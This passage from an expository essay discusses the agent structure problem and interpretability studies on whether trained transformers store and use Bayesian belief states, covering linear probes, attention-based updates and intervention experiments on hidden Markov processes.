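The 20-reading regulators are an example of how this could happen. If the memory sometimes slips from one value to the next, a regulator that stores k would make the wrong purchase at only one of the 20 prices. A regulator with randomly assigned colours would use the row for an unrelated posterior, and so make the wrong purchase at about seven prices on average. Selection for tolerance of small faults would therefore favour a memory that keeps the posteriors in order, which the two-stage theorem does not require. Wentworth thinks modularity does not even have an adequate definition yet. The usual measures, which are based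 on finding clusters in a neural network treated as a graph, seem to him too crude to support a good theorem.

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and Wentworth restated the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). Alex Altair made it more formal in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), after a project with a team that included Harwood. His working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model that it updates from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to select among those results.

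The main obstacle is that a look-up table, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations, can produce any behaviour over a finite time without a planning module. Altair proposes to run every possible policy in every environment of some class, and to keep only those that perform well and have a description below some maximum length. The hope is that the remaining policies must have more and more agent structure as the runs get longer, the required performance rises and the maximum length shrinks. The maximum must stay large enough to admit a true agent, or no good policy would remain. The environments must also be varied, because in mazes without loops a policy that always follows the left wall reaches the end despite having none of the three parts.

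A table for the 20-reading problem, with an entry for each string at each price, has about 21 million entries, and ten more readings would multiply the number of strings by 1,024. A program that counts 1s stays about the same length, so a length limit would rule out the table. That limit would not distinguish a program that converts the count into a probability from one that converts the price into a count, because both are short. A limit on computing time would not favour calculation over the table, because looking up an entry is fast. Altair also proposes robustness as a filter, because a larger class of environments would include cases for which a given table has no entry.

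Garrabrant did not regard the table as a direct counterexample. In the longer version of his conjecture, the agent-like architecture may be in the program itself, in its causal history or in the process that brought the program to somebody's attention. The table of 420 purchases is consistent with this version if its designer filled it in with Bayes' rule.

Recent results leave the question of internal structure open. Ruffini proves that the more a regulator simplifies the world's output, measured by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, the less probable are explanations in which the regulator and the world share little information. Harwood and colleagues cite Altair's agent structure problem, which asks whether a policy that performs robustly well must have some agent structure. But the n log₂ m bits they derive describe a policy, which in their set-up is a list with one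 action for each state. Altair wrote in 2024 that there was not yet even a conjecture, because the central terms, including the degree of agent structure, were undefined. *Agent structure problem*, a wiki entry by his group, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

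## Whether trained networks keep a posterior

One commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post argued that the two-stage theorem also covers artificial neural networks, because training strengthens the parts of a network that make nearly optimal decisions. On varied tasks, the commenter expected those parts to include one that stores a compressed version of the training data, keeping whatever has mattered to performance so far, and later combines it with new input. The commenter concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environment.

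Wentworth called these points basically correct. He added that one must first decide which parts of a network correspond to the regulator, the memory, the two inputs and the outcome, and that the answer varies by architecture. There are two natural ways to make this assignment, and the theorem's four conditions hold to different degrees in each.

### The weights as memory

In Wentworth's machine-learning example, X is the training data, M is the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and Y is a new input. S is the rule that connects inputs to labels, and the posterior is a probability distribution over possible rules.

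The condition that information arrives in two rounds fits trained networks well, because after training, the training data can affect the output only through the weights. The condition of optimal play holds approximately at best.

Tests that involve only single predictions can fail the richness condition. Suppose the rule is the bias of a coin. One training set shows that the coin is fair, and another leaves an even chance that it always lands heads or always lands tails. The best prediction for a single toss is a 1/2 probability of heads in both cases, so if every test is a single toss, the network can have the same weights after both training sets. A test must require the joint probability of several tosses to distinguish these posteriors.

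The minimal-memory condition fits trained networks worst, because ordinary training does not penalize stored bits. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) trained a language model with 110 million weights on about 102 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 3.5 billion bits, while the whole corpus takes up at most about 1.5 billion. Limited storage therefore does not force such a network to discard anything.

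### The activations as memory

Alternatively, X can be the tokens a language model has read so far, and M its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. S is the hidden state of the process that produces the text. Y is the tokens that come next, and the game is to predict the token after them. Most experiments test this version because researchers can choose a simple process and calculate the correct posterior after every token.

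How well the two-round condition fits a network depends on its architecture. A recurrent network carries a fixed list of numbers from one token to the next, and that list is a memory in the theorem's sense. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can use attention to read its activations at every earlier position, so past tokens can affect future predictions without passing through the activations at the current position. If M includes the activations at every position, it contains the whole text and is no longer a bottleneck. Training also doesn't penalize the use of activations.

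Richness can hold even for a model that predicts only one token at a time, because information that doesn't help predict the next token may help predict a later one. Suppose a process produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a model that forgot the first bit would have to guess the third, which it could otherwise predict with certainty.

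Each possible continuation of the text acts as a separate game, so a long future has the same effect as many goals, even though the task never changes. If two posteriors give different probabilities to some future sequence, then at some point along that sequence they give different probabilities for the next token. Only the correct probability gets the best value of the usual training score, so no other output can tie with it.

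This argument cannot distinguish between posteriors that make the same predictions about every possible future. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, note that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same text, and they expect a network to represent the states of the smallest one. They cite a proof that an optimal recurrent network must keep all the information about the past needed to predict the entire future. They say the implication for transformers is much less obvious, so they examined transformers empirically.

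### Belief states in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and produces tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. Their main example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.05. The new state produces its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

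A belief state is the posterior over the hidden states given the tokens so far. After a single A, the three probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A second A changes them to 0.975, 0.013 and 0.013, while a B changes them to 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. Because the probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales.

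The transformer had four layers and a context of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues recorded its residual stream, a list of 64 numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts the belief state b from the activations a as

b ≈ Wa + c

The fit minimises the squared error, using the same matrix W and vector c for all sequences. The probe found a two-dimensional plane in the 64-dimensional space on which the activations reproduced the fractal.

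A flexible enough probe might produce such a picture from anything, so they ran controls. The fit improved gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80%. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong sequences, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle.

These controls do not rule out the possibility that the network represents only its next-token prediction. In Mess3, such a network would give the same result, since the next-token probabilities determine the belief state. The process with two random bits and their XOR can distinguish the two explanations, because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between belief states in the network with the correct distances. The correct distances accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's distances,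 while distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%.

For that process, no single layer contained the full belief state, and the probe recovered it only from the activations of all layers together. The last layer needs to distinguish only belief states that lead to different next-token predictions, so the network can discard other distinctions before that layer.

The theorem does not predict a linear fit, because it allows any labelling of the posteriors. A transformer with hand-set weights can solve the XOR task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The linear arrangement that training produces is therefore an additional empirical finding.

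### How attention builds the posterior

Bayes' rule updates a posterior one token at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Its attention computes a weighted sum of contributions from earlier positions, with weights that cannot be negative. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer turns such a sum into the posterior.

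Each token supplies its own correction to the prior, as if it were the only evidence:

estimate = P(S) + Σ [P(S | one earlier token) − P(S)], summed over the tokens so far

In a version of Mess3 where the state persists with probability 0.7 and produces its own token with probability 0.6, each correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 for every step back. After two As, the formula gives the state that favours A a probability of 1/3 + 0.267 + 0.147 = 0.747, compared with the correct posterior of 0.735. The error grows as A repeats, and after a long run of As the formula approaches 0.926 while the correct value levels off at 0.818.

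Piotrowski and colleagues found this structure in the trained network. Its attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and decayed exponentially, and the contributions of the three tokens pointed towards the corners of a triangle. The activations after attention formed a fractal that matched the formula but differed from the fractal of the belief states. The rest of the layer, which processes each position separately, then bent the first fractal into the second.

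Their account also predicts that a single attention head can fail when the hidden state usually changes at each step. The decay factor can then be negative, so that a token one step back counts against its state and a token two steps back counts for it. A single head cannot produce these alternating signs. In these cases, one-head transformers represented the belief states incompletely and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

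This network never applies Bayes' rule to a stored posterior. The previous section's argument about a memory that must be ready after every reading does not apply to it, because attention can still access the original tokens.

A small transformer may also be summarising a window of recent tokens. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on a different three-state process. It attended to a few recent tokens, and its output weights almost exactly matched the best linear predictor from the last eight. The two findings are compatible, because a sum of separate corrections is also a linear function of recent tokens.

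### Whether the network uses the posterior

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues said they had not tested whether their network uses it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They changed the activations along the probe's directions to represent a different belief state, then checked whether the next-token probabilities changed to those implied by that state.

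| How they found the directions | Error in reading the posterior | Error in the predictions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct training on the results of interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe read the posterior about forty times more accurately than the penalised one, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. It had found something like the dial in the previous section, which nothing responds to. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this, because on sequences left out of the fit the ordinary probe was still about ten times more accurate than the penalised one and still useless for changing the output.

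The cause is the formula for a probe's weight along each independent direction of the activations:

w = covariance with the target / (variance of the activations + λ/n)

Here n is the number of samples and λ is the penalty, which is zero for an ordinary probe. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance. One such direction accounted for over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by testing which probe best controlled the output, so their method relies on interventions as well as the fit.

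The better directions do control the output, but this is weak evidence that they encode the posterior. Emneby and colleagues intervened at the last step before the output, in a process where the next-token probabilities and the belief state carry the same information. A network that held only the next-token probabilities at that point could pass the same test.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on sequences from two interacting agents, each with its own hidden state. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent from separate parts of the activation space, with R² of at least 0.992. When they replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new combination. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. Such changes did not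 work well for some other processes.

The separation matters because a joint posterior over several variables can be very large. If the two agents have three hidden states each and one of them has three possible actions, the joint distribution has 26 free probabilities, while the two separate beliefs have 10. Here too, the trained network has more structure than the two-stage theorem requires.

### Large models and natural text

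In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing language models, the largest with about 9 billion weights, without further training. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they newly designed. The language model had to learn from the same text both how the process works and which state it is in. Its predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

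From then on, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. These scores overstate how much the models had learned about the processes, since the probes also scored well on text in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. The difference between the two scores is the informative figure, and it varied across processes and models roughly as the theory predicts, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.86. For two of the four families of processes, the activations also contained more information about the belief state than the next-token probabilities could explain.

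Balcells and colleagues then changed the belief state at the last ten positions. The predictions shifted to those implied by the new belief state, but did not shift this way when a random belief state was inserted. They avoided the problem with ordinary probes by fitting the map from belief states to activations instead, which finds directions in which the activations change with the belief. A belief state includes the next-token prediction, though, and that part could explain the effect. Changing only the rest of the belief state still affected the later layers. They leave open whether it affects predictions beyond the next token, which correspond to the later games that the theorem depends on.

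Dai and colleagues compared 12 language models with several known methods for predicting such sequences, and no single method matched the models across all 75 processes. Activations in the models' early layers contained information useful for prediction, but later layers bypassed it. Their interventions, like those of Emneby and colleagues, therefore support the conclusion that researchers must test separately whether information can be read from a model's activations and whether the model uses it.

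Jerpelea moved closer to ordinary language by hiding a variable in natural-looking text. He had one language model write the text while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction usually lasted about 20 tokens and then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because he controlled this process and had the writing model, he could calculate the exact posterior over the directions. He then trained the smaller 110-million-weight model on the text alone.

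The probe's R² was 0.49, and it identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven still reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction, which takes no knowledge of the ring. The two models performed the same on tokens before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring cannot help.

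Training may also have stored the ring itself. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only tokens before the first change, and measured how well the eight averages fit a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fit best in the trained model but did not stand out in the controls. This bears on whether the weights act as a memory of the training data, but it concerns how the variable changes, and Jerpelea did not intervene to test whether the model uses the circle.

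### Posteriors in untrained networks

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on processes with four hidden states, varying how much the tokens reveal about the state. All came close to the best possible predictions. Probes recovered the posterior with an R² of 0.93 when the tokens were informative and 0.78 when they were nearly uninformative.

However, probes on an identical network with random weights did about as well, and so did probes on a plain list of the last four tokens. The token-list probes were considerably more accurate when the tokens were less informative. This is because a probe can calculate an approximate posterior from anything that preserves the recent tokens in a usable form.

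In a more discriminating test, X replaced the activations at one position with activations from another sequence and measured the change in the output with a divergence that is zero when two distributions are equal. The change was larger when the two sequences were in different inferred states than when they were in the same one, by 0.227 for informative tokens, 0.072 for moderately informative ones and 0.002 for nearly uninformative ones. The networks thus distinguished the inferred states when the tokens gave good evidence about them, and barely did so otherwise.

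These results don't show that a network's memory is minimal. A probe for the posterior ignores everything else in the activations, so it would fit just as well if the network also stored the complete text. The small transformer trained by Dai and colleagues seems to keep a readable record of recent tokens, and those tokens can differ even when the posterior is the same. Showing that a memory is minimal would require showing that different sequences with equal posteriors lead to activations that can't be told apart.
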